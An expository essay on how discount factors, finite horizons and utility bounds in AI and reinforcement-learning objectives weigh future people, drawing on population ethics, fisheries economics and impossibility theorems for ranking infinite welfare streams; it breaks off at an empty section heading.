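# Discounting, finite horizons and bounded utility in AI objectives, and what they imply for future generations

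## How an AI objective weighs time and numbers

An AI objective is a rule that assigns a number to each possible course of events, so that a computer system can search for the behaviour with the highest number. Most such rules come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving numerical feedback, and from decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. Designers often multiply later rewards by a shrinking factor, stop counting at some date, or put a ceiling on the total. They do this because an endless sum may have no finite value, and because without a ceiling a tiny chance of a vast reward can determine every choice. But when the number represents people's wellbeing, these adjustments also determine how much a person counts if they live late or among many others.

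### Reward, return and horizon

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the agent picks an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number that measures the value of that action in that state. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onwards, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

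Suppose an agent manages a wood for a village and acts once a decade. It can fell the trees now and supply timber for 10 houses, or wait ten decades, when they would supply 20. If it waits, there is a one-in-five chance that fire destroys the wood first. Its reward is the number of houses supplied. Felling now has an expected return of 10 and waiting has an expected return of 0.8 × 20 = 16, so the agent waits.

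A discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number, usually just below 1, that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. With it, the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. At γ = 0.99, waiting is worth 16 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 14.5, so the agent still waits. At γ = 0.9, with the wood and the village unchanged, waiting is worth only about 5.6, so the agent fells the trees today.

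According to Murphy, the discount factor γ keeps the return finite when a task has no end, provided the rewards themselves are bounded, and encourages the agent to reach its goals sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a rule of thumb that the effective horizon, the span beyond which discounted rewards add little, is about 1/(1−γ) steps, or roughly 100 steps at γ = 0.99. That would be a thousand years for the wood, where each step is ten years, but ten seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second.

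With a finite horizon, the designer fixes an end date and the objective counts only what happens before it. Since the sum then has a last term, γ can be 1. With a horizon of five decades, the village's agent fells the trees at once, because the 20 later houses would come after the end date.

There is another reading of γ, on which it expresses no impatience at all. A factor of 0.99 can stand for a 1 per cent chance, at each step, that the whole interaction ends. A later reward is then worth just as much if it arrives, and is merely less likely to arrive. The two readings produce identical behaviour and have quite different justifications, since evidence about fires or extinction bears on the hazard and has no bearing on impatience. (In the example the 0.8 already covers fire. A designer who also lowered γ on account of fire would count it twice.)

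In practice few designers have either reading in mind. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) compare discounting across biology, economics and machine learning. They find that reinforcement learning researchers treat γ mostly as a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training, and choose its value for computational convenience. According to Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, economists put much of their effort into specifying an objective and estimating it from data, while engineers typically take the objective as given and ask whether they can compute a good policy for it. An engineer can therefore have good technical reasons for a choice of γ without considering it as a judgement about people.

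### Expected utility and its ceiling

The wood example already involved a gamble, and the standard theory of gambles is expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an act's expected utility as the result of multiplying each possible outcome's probability by its utility and adding up the products. An outcome's utility is a number for how preferable it is. Maximising expected return is the case where the utility is the return.

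Utility need not rise in proportion to the amount of a good. In Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example, it makes sense for a rich man, but not for a pauper, to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000. Each additional ducat adds less utility the more a person already has.

A bounded utility function has a fixed limit that no outcome, however large, can exceed. If the village's utility equals the number of houses up to 12 and stays at 12 for any larger number, waiting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, against 10 for felling. The agent therefore fells the trees, even with no discounting and no end date. The bound keeps the three possible outcomes (no houses, 10, 20) in the same order but changes the differences in utility between them, and under uncertainty the choice depends on those differences.

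### Comparing futures with different numbers of people

Counting houses leaves out the effect a choice now can have on how many people there will be, which matters over a century. A population axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better when they differ in who exists and how many. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Population axiology*, sets out the main candidates as formulas. Two imaginary worlds from the survey article *Population Ethics* show how these theories differ. World A has 100 people with wellbeing 10 each, and world B has 200 people with wellbeing 5 each. In the table, N is the number of people and Q is their average wellbeing. The critical level of 2 and the particular curve in the last row are illustrative.

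| View | Value of a world | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | N × Q | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average | Q | 10 | 5 |
| Critical-level | N × (Q − 2) | 800 | 600 |
| Variable-value | Q × 100N/(100 + N) | 500 | 333 |

On the total view, an extra life adds its own wellbeing to a world's value, however many other people exist. This implies what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that for any world, no matter how good, there is a better one in which a large enough population has lives barely worth living.

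The average view ranks populations by their average welfare, regardless of size. It avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it can rank adding a few miserable lives above adding many good lives that fall below the average.

Under a critical-level view, a life's value is its wellbeing minus some threshold, so adding a life that is worth living but falls below the threshold makes the world worse.

On a variable-value view, each additional life adds less value as the population grows. The view is close to the total view for small populations and approaches the average view for large ones, where it has some of the average view's problems.

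Greaves reports a series of proofs that no axiology can satisfy all the conditions on certain short lists, though each condition is attractive, so choosing an axiology looks like choosing which intuition to give up. For the long-run future, the important division is between additive views, such as the total and critical-level views, which add up a separate contribution from each life, and non-additive views, which do not. Tarsney and Thomas observe in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) that additive views support arguments from astronomical scale, according to which it is overwhelmingly important that humanity survives and becomes numerous. Non-additive views need not support these arguments.

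All of these views rank whole histories. They cover everyone who ever lives, and none of the four formulas contains a date.

### From an objective to a weight on each life

The link to AI objectives is short. Let the reward at each step be the summed wellbeing of the people then alive. With no discounting, no end date and no ceiling, the return is the total view's measure of value. Now put the devices back. Write G for the discounted return and let the agent maximise f(G), where f is a curve that flattens towards a limit. Add one more person, who lives at step t with wellbeing w, and suppose this is a small addition to the whole. The objective rises by approximately

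f′(G) × γᵗ × w

where f′(G) is the slope of the curve at the level that everyone else's wellbeing has already reached. The factor γᵗ depends only on when the person lives. The slope depends on how many others there are and how well they fare. A finite horizon replaces γᵗ with 1 before the end date and 0 after it.

In the wood example, suppose each house represents one household and all households are equally well off. With γ = 0.9 per decade, a household housed a century from now gets about 35 per cent of the weight of one housed today. With a five-decade horizon, it gets no weight. With utility capped at 12, the last eight of the twenty households add nothing, regardless of when they are housed.

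Discounting and horizons determine how an objective weighs time, and bounds determine how it weighs numbers, but these roles overlap somewhat. Discounting and a cap on each step's reward together bound the total. If no step can contribute more than 1, then at γ = 0.99 no future can be worth more than 100. Averaging also mixes the effects of time and numbers. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models a family line that can value its descendants in total, on average, or somewhere between. Moving away from the total view raises the effective discount rate on later generations when the line is growing and lowers it when the line is shrinking. For example, a designer who scores each period by the average wellbeing of those alive gives each person one share in N, so if the population doubles over a century, each later person counts for half as much as each person did at the start.

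Some designers make such weights explicit. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that an AI system maximise a measure of human power across time. One parameter discounts later power. Another sets an aversion to inequality between periods, which gives extra weight to periods when people have little power, regardless of their order. The designer therefore chooses separately how much to discount later periods and how much extra weight to give periods of low power.

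How discounting treats later people depends on what the reward measures. If it measures goods, such as houses or money, there is a good reason to discount even if later people matter equally, because they may be richer and an extra house does less for someone who already has plenty. Economists combine this reason with pure time preference in the Ramsey rule, which sets the discount rate for goods at δ + ηg. Here δ (delta) is pure time preference, the rate at which wellbeing loses weight only because it comes later, η (eta) measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. With g at 2 per cent, η at 1 and δ at zero, goods lose 2 per cent of their weight a year while wellbeing loses none.

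*What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* points out that the growth-based calculation suits only very small changes in a person's wealth, and that most choices between generations are not like that. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, examines the ethical case for pure time preference and the economic case from growth, and finds that discount rates are a poor guide to climate policy whichever case they rest on.

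A reinforcement-learning objective multiplies future rewards by a discount factor, γ, which has no separate terms for pure time preference (δ) and for future people being richer (ηg). If the reward tracks wellbeing, it should already account for descendants being richer. A γ below 1 then amounts to pure time preference, unless it represents a real chance that the future never comes.

### When the weights matter

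For most AI systems, how the objective weighs time and numbers has no moral significance. A video game agent's discount factor sets how it trades points now against points later, and no one's welfare depends on those points. Much the same is true of a warehouse robot with an effective horizon of a few minutes. The weights start to matter morally when the reward tracks something people's lives depend on and the agent's choices can affect people not yet born.

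An objective that allocated land, energy or investment over centuries would meet both conditions, and it would serve the same function as a discount rate in public policy. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) describes discounting in policy as taking an explicit stand on how income is distributed across generations. It adds that nobody can ask unborn people what they would prefer, and that in practice governments do not ask the living either. An engineer who chose γ to make training converge would take the same stand without noticing.

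In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research group Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) list errors that could each, alone, lose most of the value of the future. The list includes errors about population ethics and the discount rate, as well as the treatment of digital beings, the nature of wellbeing and the allocation of resources in space. Such errors are possible even in a prosperous world. They ask the reader to picture a hundred billion people living happily and freely, with nobody feeling that anything is missing, in a future that is still worth only a small fraction of what it could have been.

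Moorhouse and MacAskill define the "fraction" of value a future achieves on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future humanity could realistically reach is 1. A future is worth one half if it is as good as a coin toss between those two. On this scale, a mistake about population ethics can lose nearly all the value by leading to a population that is too small or too large. If the total view is right, a small and very happy civilisation misses almost all the value a huge one could have had. On a critical-level or variable-value view, the huge population of less happy people may be the failure. They argue that no choice is safe on all of these views, and they do not say which is correct.

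One error can do so much damage, they explain, because value may behave like a product. If five independent factors each score between 0 and 1 at random, the average factor is 0.5 but the expected product is only about 0.03. This modelling choice matters a lot, because if the factors were averaged instead, a complete failure on one of the five would lower value by at most a fifth of its maximum. The product seems the better model for the two errors at issue here. An agent that gives later lives a weight near zero has almost no reason to bring good ones about, and doing well on autonomy or diversity in the meantime does not make up for that.

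Moorhouse and MacAskill use "a wrong discount rate" to mean mistaken pure time preference, which leads future generations to use up resources quickly when slower use would achieve more. They compare two valuations that agree about what makes any single year good, except that one takes off 2 per cent for each successive year after 2100. An option improves the next year by some amount and makes every year from 2250, for the rest of a million years, worse by half that amount. They write that the discounting valuation would favour this option, but this is slightly off, because at 2 per cent the discounted losses are about 1.2 times the gain. The claim holds if the losses begin in 2270, when the discounted losses are about four-fifths of the gain. Without discounting, the losses from the original option are roughly half a million times the gain.

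## Exponential discounting and the weight of later lives

Multiplying by the same factor γ at every step is called exponential discounting. Economists usually quote a yearly rate, δ, while engineers quote the factor γ. If each step is a year, γ equals 1/(1+δ), so a rate of 2 per cent gives a γ of about 0.9804.

Suppose the reward is the same number R at every step, forever. The return G is then today's R plus γ times an identical return that starts one step later, so G = R + γG, which gives G = R/(1−γ). *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of R = 1 and γ = 0.9, where the infinite sum is 10. Most of what follows, for both robots and future people, comes from this formula.

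### Why engineers set γ below 1

Without discounting, a policy that earns 1 per step forever and a policy that earns 2 per step forever both have an infinite return, so an agent that compares returns cannot tell which is better. Discounting solves this problem as long as rewards are bounded. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if no reward is larger than R_max, the discounted total cannot exceed R_max/(1−γ), and everything after step n adds at most R_max × γⁿ⁺¹/(1−γ). Discounting isn't needed for this purpose in a task that ends, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats it as optional there.

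A γ below 1 also makes the algorithms converge. Many of them compute a value for each state, which is the return an agent can expect from there on. This value equals the reward for the best action in that state plus γ times the value of the state that follows. An algorithm can start from arbitrary guesses and apply this rule to every state repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the old guesses by γ, so it shrinks the largest error by at least that factor, a property called contraction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits contraction with the strong convergence guarantees of these methods. At γ = 0.9, 44 passes bring the largest error below 1 per cent of its initial size. At 0.99 the same improvement can take 459 passes, and at 0.999 about 4,600. At γ = 1 the argument no longer guarantees any improvement.

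An agent that learns from experience must also estimate values from sampled runs, and each later reward adds random error. If each reward carries independent noise with a variance of 1, the discounted sum has a variance of 1/(1−γ²), which is about 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls γ a "forgetting factor" and uses it to control this accumulated noise. In *UGAE*, Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2023) describe a trade-off. A low γ biases the estimates and can leave the agent unable to plan far enough ahead, while a high γ adds noise from a distant future that is often irrelevant to the decision. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) warn that a γ close to 1 can make training slow and severely unstable.

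Designers sometimes train with a lower γ because it improves learning, not because later rewards matter less to the goal. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that for several learning methods, reducing γ is equivalent to adding a penalty term that discourages the system from fitting chance patterns in its data. A designer who cares about returns at γ = 0.99 may train at 0.95 because, with little data, the resulting policy does better even when judged at 0.99. This advantage shrinks as data accumulate.

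Textbooks tend to list these technical reasons alongside different ones. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) traces the reading of 1−γ as a chance of stopping back to the 1950s. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) mentions that people and animals seem to prefer immediate rewards, that money received early can earn interest, and that a γ below 1 makes theorems and algorithms easier to construct. Interest is a good reason to discount money but not wellbeing, because wellbeing can't be invested.

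Some roboticists would rather not discount. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, call the discount factor γ an arbitrary device with little meaning in most engineering problems. They recommend adding up true costs, such as time or energy, until the agent reaches its goal, and they prove that, under certain conditions, discounting stops the agent from reaching it. Suppose a robot uses 1 unit of energy on every step it waits, and could end its task at once with a climb that uses 12. Without discounting, waiting forever uses infinite energy, so the robot climbs. At γ = 0.9, the discounted total for waiting forever is only 10, so the robot never climbs. Discounting gives a permanent loss a finite total, so an agent may accept that loss to avoid a larger immediate one.

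### A discount factor needs a step length

The effective horizon is counted in steps, so a γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 seconds if each step lasts a second, or 100 years if each lasts a year. Engineers who change the speed of a controller therefore have to adjust γ to keep the same horizon in time. In one experiment, *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) gives an agent 10 seconds to bring a pendulum upright, with control steps of 50, 10 or 2 milliseconds. The corresponding discount factors are 0.99, 0.998 and 0.9996, so the effective horizon is always 5 seconds. In general, the discount factor per step is the discount factor per unit of time raised to the power of the step length. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) applies this rule even in comparison runs that leave the other settings alone, because shorter steps would otherwise shorten the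 agent's horizon and make the comparison unfair.

A controller whose effective horizon is too short can neglect the processes that matter. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) simulate an engine in which a wave of combustion takes about 3.7 units of model time to circle the chamber. The slowest processes take 10 to 100 units. A controller with γ = 0.99 that acted every 0.01 units would have an effective horizon of one unit, less than the time the wave takes to complete one lap.

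By the same conversion, ordinary settings are far from any rate that economists discuss. With one step a second, even γ = 0.9999 gives an effective horizon of under three hours. To discount at 2 per cent a year, an agent that acts once a day needs a γ of about 0.999946, and one that acts ten times a second needs about 0.99999999994, which a computer using ordinary single-precision numbers would round to 1. Values this close to 1 run into the technical problems that favour a low γ. With daily steps, the effective horizon is about 18,400 steps, and the error-shrinking procedure described above could need some 85,000 passes to reduce the error as much as 44 passes do at γ = 0.9. A designer who wants a fast-acting system to give weight to the next century must therefore accept more computation and more noise, or find a way to let the system plan in longer steps.

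### Two per cent a year

Suppose an AI's objective is the summed wellbeing of everyone alive in each year, discounted at 2 per cent a year. The weight on later people's wellbeing then halves every 35 years.

| Years from now | Weight of one life | Lives at that date that weigh as much as one now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 35 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 7 |
| 200 | 0.019 | 52 |
| 500 | 0.00005 | 20,000 |
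| 1,000 | 0.0000000025 | 400 million |

Suppose an agent with this objective could save either one person today or 19,000 people five centuries from now, all with equally long and happy lives ahead of them. It would save the one person today. A life a thousand years from now gets about 2.5 billionths of the weight of a life today, so the agent would save one person now even if more people than currently live in the United States would die then as a result.

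(Strictly, the discount applies to years and not to lives, so it also operates within a life. The eightieth year of a child born today has about a fifth of the weight of the first. But two lives of the same length and quality that start a century apart still stand in the ratio of 1 to 0.14, which is why the table can speak of lives.)

If the population stays at its present size and wellbeing for ever, the discounted value of the whole future is 1/(1−γ), or 51, times the value of the present year. About 86 per cent of that total falls within the first century and 98 per cent within the first two. All the years from the two-hundredth onwards are together worth 0.97 times as much as the present year.

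A lower rate slows the decline in weight, but the decline is still exponential. At 0.1 per cent a year, a life's weight takes almost 2,000 years to fall to 0.14, and a constant population that lasts forever has the same total weight as 1,001 years of that population at present weight. People in the year 3000 count for much more than they would at a higher rate, but the weight of anyone living 100,000 years from now is still vanishingly small.

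### When population growth outruns the discount rate

The figure of 51 years assumed a constant population. Let the population instead grow at a rate n, starting from N people, and let everyone have wellbeing w each year. The population in year t is N(1+n)ᵗ and the weight on each person is 1/(1+δ)ᵗ, so year t contributes

N × w × [(1+n)/(1+δ)]ᵗ

If n is smaller than δ, the fraction in brackets is below 1, so each later year contributes less than the one before, and the sum is N × w × (1+δ)/(δ−n). At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the sum is 102 times the value of the present year if the population grows by 1 per cent a year, 1,020 times if it grows by 1.9 per cent, and 34 times if it shrinks by 1 per cent. In each case the total value of all later generations has a fixed upper limit, however long humanity lasts.

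When the population growth rate n equals the discount rate δ, each year contributes as much as the present one, so the total is infinite. When n is higher than δ, the far future contributes more than the near future and dominates every choice, even though each person in it has a tiny weight. In both cases, the agent must again compare infinite totals. The engineers' guarantee of a finite total assumed bounded rewards, but the summed wellbeing of an ever-growing population is unbounded.

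Sustained growth at such a rate is physically impossible, though. At 2 per cent a year, eight billion people would become about 3 billion billion after a thousand years, or more than 6,000 for each square metre of the Earth's surface. Moving into space would not sustain this growth for long. If settlers spread outwards at a fixed top speed, the volume they reach after t years grows with the cube of t, so its yearly growth rate is roughly 3/t, which falls below 2 per cent after 150 years. If population is roughly proportional to the volume settled, any constant discount rate above zero eventually exceeds the growth rate, and the discounted value of the future is finite. That value depends heavily on the discount rate and the speed of early growth.

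### Harvesting a renewable stock

Comparing a growth rate with a discount rate is also central to fisheries economics, where the consequences for a living population are well worked out. Morey (1980), in *Fishery Economics*, imagines a manager who chooses each year's catch to maximise the discounted value of all catches, net of costs. The stock is x tonnes and grows by F(x) tonnes a year if left alone. The discount rate δ applies to the money value of the catch, whatever the reason for discounting it.

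The manager should fish until the gain from catching one more tonne today equals the discounted value of the later catches that tonne would have made possible if left in the water. Suppose fishing costs nothing. A tonne left in the water lets the manager catch F′(x) more tonnes every year for ever, where F′(x) is the slope of the growth curve, and that stream is worth F′(x)/δ tonnes today. A tonne caught today is worth one tonne, so the two are equal when F′(x) = δ.

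Biologists often describe the growth of a population in a limited habitat with the logistic curve, F(x) = rx(1−x/K). The number r is the growth rate when the stock is small, and K is the largest stock the habitat can support. The slope of this curve is r(1−2x/K), and setting it equal to δ gives the best stock:

x* = (K/2)(1−δ/r)

For a fishery with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes and r of 5 per cent, the formula gives these results.

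| Discount rate | Best stock (tonnes) | Catch each year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 12.5 |
| 2% | 300 | 10.5 |
| 4% | 100 | 4.5 |
| 5% or more | 0 | 0 |

Once δ reaches r, the best plan is to catch every fish. For a species that grows more slowly, this happens at a lower discount rate. If r is 1 per cent, a stock of 500 tonnes can supply 2.5 tonnes a year for ever. At a 2 per cent discount rate, that supply is worth 125 tonnes today, whereas catching everything at once yields 500. Without discounting, the steady catch adds up to more than 500 tonnes after 200 years.

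In two 1973 papers, *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* and *The Economics of Overexploitation* (published in *Science*), Clark showed that driving a species to extinction can be the most profitable plan when the discount rate is high, the species grows slowly, and benefits rise in proportion to the catch. This holds even if harvesters seek only ordinary profit and understand the species' biology. The blue whale became the standard example.

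Later work showed how much depends on the other assumptions. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, stresses that harvesting leads to extinction only if the last animals are still worth catching. When fish are scattered over an ocean, the catch per boat falls towards zero as they become rare, so the cost of catching a fish eventually exceeds any price and some of the stock survives. For animals that stay in dense groups, such as the Peruvian anchovy, fishing may stay cheap down to the last catch. Cropper, Lee and Pannu (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, allow benefits that are not proportional to the catch. They find that a discount rate above the species' growth potential then makes extinction optimal only if the initial stock is small.

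But a low discount rate does not guarantee a species' survival either. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, considers species that need a minimum number of animals to reproduce successfully. If the stock starts only slightly above that minimum, it recovers so slowly that harvesting it to extinction is worth more than letting it recover, even at a low discount rate, provided that it is still profitable to catch some of the animals once the stock is below the minimum. We also cannot always infer people's discount rate from the fact that they ruined a fishery. Morey points out that where anyone may fish, a fish that one fisherman leaves in the water will be caught by another, so each of them acts as if the future counted for nothing, whatever they actually care about.

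The analogy with people holds best for people who live off a stock. In Cropper's model, the resource is not essential for survival. If it is essential, the outcome is less abrupt. If wellbeing rises by the same amount each time a person's consumption doubles, and the stock grows at a rate r with no crowding, the best plan by the agent's own measure is to consume a share δ of the stock each year. The stock then changes at the rate r−δ. With r at 1 per cent and δ at 2 per cent, it shrinks by 1 per cent a year and never reaches zero, but after 500 years people would have less than 1 per cent of what their ancestors consumed.

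The analogy is weaker where the fishery owner's discount rate comes from the return on other investments. An owner who sells 500 tonnes of fish and invests the money at 2 per cent receives the value of 10 tonnes a year indefinitely, four times what the slow-growing stock could supply. If the owner passes the investment on, later people may be better off than if the fish had been left in the sea, unless they valued the species for itself. But an agent that discounts wellbeing at 2 per cent out of pure time preference gives later people's wellbeing about 2 per cent less weight for each year of delay, and need not have set aside anything for them.

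The harvest in Clark's model corresponds to a benefit for people now that leaves later people fewer or worse off. It would also be wrong to treat humanity itself as the stock, because a fish in the model has value only once it is caught, whereas an objective that counts wellbeing values people for living, and ending their lives brings in no revenue.

### The price of a permanent loss

In a footnote to Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example of such a trade, in which an agent gains one unit of value now but loses half a unit in every distant year. An agent discounting at 2 per cent would still refuse the trade if the losses began after 150 years.

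Start the losses after 200 years, and the agent accepts. The sum is

½ × γ²⁰⁰/(1−γ) = ½ × 0.0191 × 51 ≈ 0.49

so a gain of one unit today outweighs the loss of half a unit in every later year, for ever. The answer changes at about year 164.

The further in the future people live, the larger the loss to them that the agent would accept for the same gain today. To gain one unit today, it would give up 391 units a year from year 500 onwards, or 7.8 million units a year from year 1,000 onwards.

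Let one unit be all the wellbeing of the present population in one year, and assume again that population and wellbeing stay constant. An agent that discounts at 2 per cent a year would count extinction next year as a loss of 50 units, so it would still give up a lot to prevent it. It would count extinction in 200 years as a loss of 0.97 units, and would accept that in exchange for doubling everyone's wellbeing this year, a gain of one unit. Population growth can reverse that choice. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year throughout, the agent would lose about 14 units from extinction in 200 years and would reject the exchange.

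Philosophers and economists disagree about whether wellbeing should be discounted at all, and a rate of zero also has awkward consequences. Morey describes a society that can give up $1 million of consumption today to gain $1 in every later period, forever. At a zero discount rate, it should accept, even if the sacrifice were $1 billion or the gain were one cent. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, $1 a year forever is worth $50 today.

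## Valuing an endless future without a fixed discount rate

A constant discount rate above zero gives lives in the distant future almost no weight, while a rate of zero can leave an agent comparing infinite totals. To look for an alternative, economists describe the future as an infinite stream, an endless list of numbers that each represent one generation's wellbeing. An objective has to rank these streams, and three requirements for the ranking seem reasonable. The first, anonymity, is that swapping the wellbeing of two generations makes a stream neither better nor worse. The second, strong Pareto, is that making one generation better off and none worse off makes a stream better. The third is that the ranking is usable, which ideally means that every stream gets a score that a computer can maximise.

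### Why the three demands conflict

In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans found that a few innocent-looking conditions on such a ranking already imply impatience. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, sets out a later version of the result with five conditions:

- A small change to a stream cannot drastically change its place in the ranking.
- The first generation's wellbeing makes a difference in at least one case.
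- The ranking of options for some generations does not depend on how the others fare.
- Two streams keep their order if both start one generation later, behind the same new first generation.
- If every generation does at least as well in one stream as in another, the first stream is at least as good.

Any ranking that meets all five conditions is a discounted sum of utilities, with a discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1. None of the conditions refers to impatience or fixes the value of γ. Koopmans preferred, on ethical grounds, to treat generations alike, but thought the mathematics had to take precedence. He later called the loss to distant generations "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin."

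Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, showed that no complete ranking can satisfy anonymity and strong Pareto and also be continuous in the sense of the first condition above. In 2003 Basu and Mitra proved, without assuming continuity, that no function giving each stream a real number can satisfy both anonymity and strong Pareto.

The proof is short when each generation's wellbeing can only be 0 or 1. Suppose some score W satisfies both conditions. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, and give the first fraction to generation 1, the second to generation 2, and so on. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream in which a generation has wellbeing 1 if its fraction is below r, and 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be the same stream with one of the zeros raised to 1. Strong Pareto makes W(y(r)) higher than W(x(r)), so there is a gap between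 the two scores.

For any larger number s, the stream x(s) has every 1 that x(r) has and infinitely many more, because infinitely many fractions lie between r and s. Moving the extra 1 in y(r) to one of those additional generations leaves the score unchanged, by anonymity. But x(s) is an improvement on the resulting stream, so W(x(s)) is higher than W(y(r)), and the gap for s lies wholly above the gap for r. The gaps for different real numbers between 0 and 1 therefore never overlap, so each contains a fraction that no other gap contains. Since there are more of these real numbers than there are fractions, W cannot exist.

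One response is to give up the score and ask only for a ranking. Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings with both properties exist, but the proof gives no way to build one. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, showed that nobody can explicitly describe such a ranking, so an engineer could not program it. (Zame also argued that nearly all pairs of streams would be ties. Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, found a counterexample to that claim and confirmed that the other results stand.)

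Another response is to require the score to rise for fewer kinds of improvement. According to *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020), the conflict remains even if the score need only rise for improvements that reach infinitely many generations. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) construct an anonymous score that rises whenever a change harms nobody and benefits all but finitely many generations. Such a score exists if wellbeing comes in levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not if it can take every value between 0 and 1.

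Their score has severe implications for future people. It ranks futures with fewer generations at the lowest level higher, and uses the next level only to break ties. A future with every generation at level 2 therefore ranks above one with the first generation at level 1 and all later ones at level 3. If infinitely many generations are at level 1, the levels of the other generations don't affect the score, so a future with every generation at level 1 ties with one that alternates between levels 1 and 3.

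### Averages, running totals and the infinitely distant future

A standard alternative to discounting in reinforcement learning, for tasks with no end, is to maximise the long-run average reward per step. This treats all dates alike, but it gives no weight to anything that lasts for a finite time. Suppose a catastrophe keeps wellbeing at −10 a year for a thousand years, after which it is 1 a year forever. The average over the first million years is 0.989, and it approaches 1 as the period lengthens, so this future has the same score as one without the catastrophe. Extinction next year and extinction after a billion good years also have the same score, because both futures have a long-run average of zero.

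In 1928 Frank Ramsey avoided infinite totals differently, by adding up how far each generation's wellbeing falls short of the best attainable level. The sum is finite only if wellbeing approaches that level fast enough. In *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (2018), Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern expect such futures to be rare, especially given the climate change that past choices have already made unavoidable.

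They also describe von Weizsäcker's overtaking criterion, which compares running totals. One stream is better than another if its running total is ahead from some date onwards. The criterion correctly ranks 2 a year above 1 a year, and it counts a finite catastrophe in full. But it leaves some pairs unranked. Compare

0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …

with the stream that puts one extra generation, at level 1, in front:

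1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

The running totals are 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 and 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, so the lead changes at every step and neither stream overtakes the other. A weaker version, the catching-up criterion, cannot rank them either. Chichilnisky and colleagues warn that an agent with such gaps in its ranking may behave unpredictably even when its situation involves no uncertainty. An engineer cannot fill the gaps with a score, because Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, prove that no real-valued function preserves the overtaking criterion.

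Sometimes there is no best plan. Suppose all generations must share one cake, and a generation's wellbeing is the square root of its slice. Sharing the cake equally among 100 generations gives a total wellbeing of 10, and among 10,000 gives 100. Dividing it equally among more generations always raises the total, but equal shares for infinitely many generations would leave everyone with nothing.

In 1996 Chichilnisky proposed a compromise that gives weight 1−ω to a discounted sum and weight ω to the level that wellbeing approaches in the long run. She objected that a discounted sum alone is a "dictatorship of the present", because if it ranks one stream of wellbeing above another, no change confined to sufficiently distant generations can reverse the ranking. Average reward has the opposite fault, since no change confined to the early generations can affect it.

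In a forest example from Lauwers, people choose between two plans. Under the first, they cut at a sustainable rate, and every generation has a wellbeing of 0.25. Under the second, n generations hold back and live at 0.1, then the next n generations live at 1 and use up the forest, which leaves nothing for anyone later. If the discount weights add up to 1, the second plan scores (1−γⁿ)(0.1+γⁿ). For any γ close to 1, some n raises this score to about 0.3025, above the 0.25 for keeping the forest. The best n is about 40 at γ = 0.98 per generation and about 800 at 0.999, so a lower discount rate postpones the loss of the forest but doesn't prevent it. By contrast, an agent using Chichilnisky's criterion keeps the forest if ω is above about 17 per cent.

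However, the extra weight on the long run does not protect people who live at any particular date. If a disaster makes everyone miserable from year 200 to year one million, after which life recovers, only the discounted part of the score falls. The criterion can also favour endless delay. Suppose a reform lowers wellbeing by 100 units in one year and raises it by 1 unit in every later year. Discounted at 2 per cent a year, the gains are worth only 50 units, so the reform lowers the discounted part of the score, but by less the later it happens. It raises the long-run part by the same amount whenever it happens. Waiting another year is therefore always better, and an agent that applied the criterion afresh each year would never reform, even though never reforming is worse than reforming late enough.

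### A discount that depends on state and action

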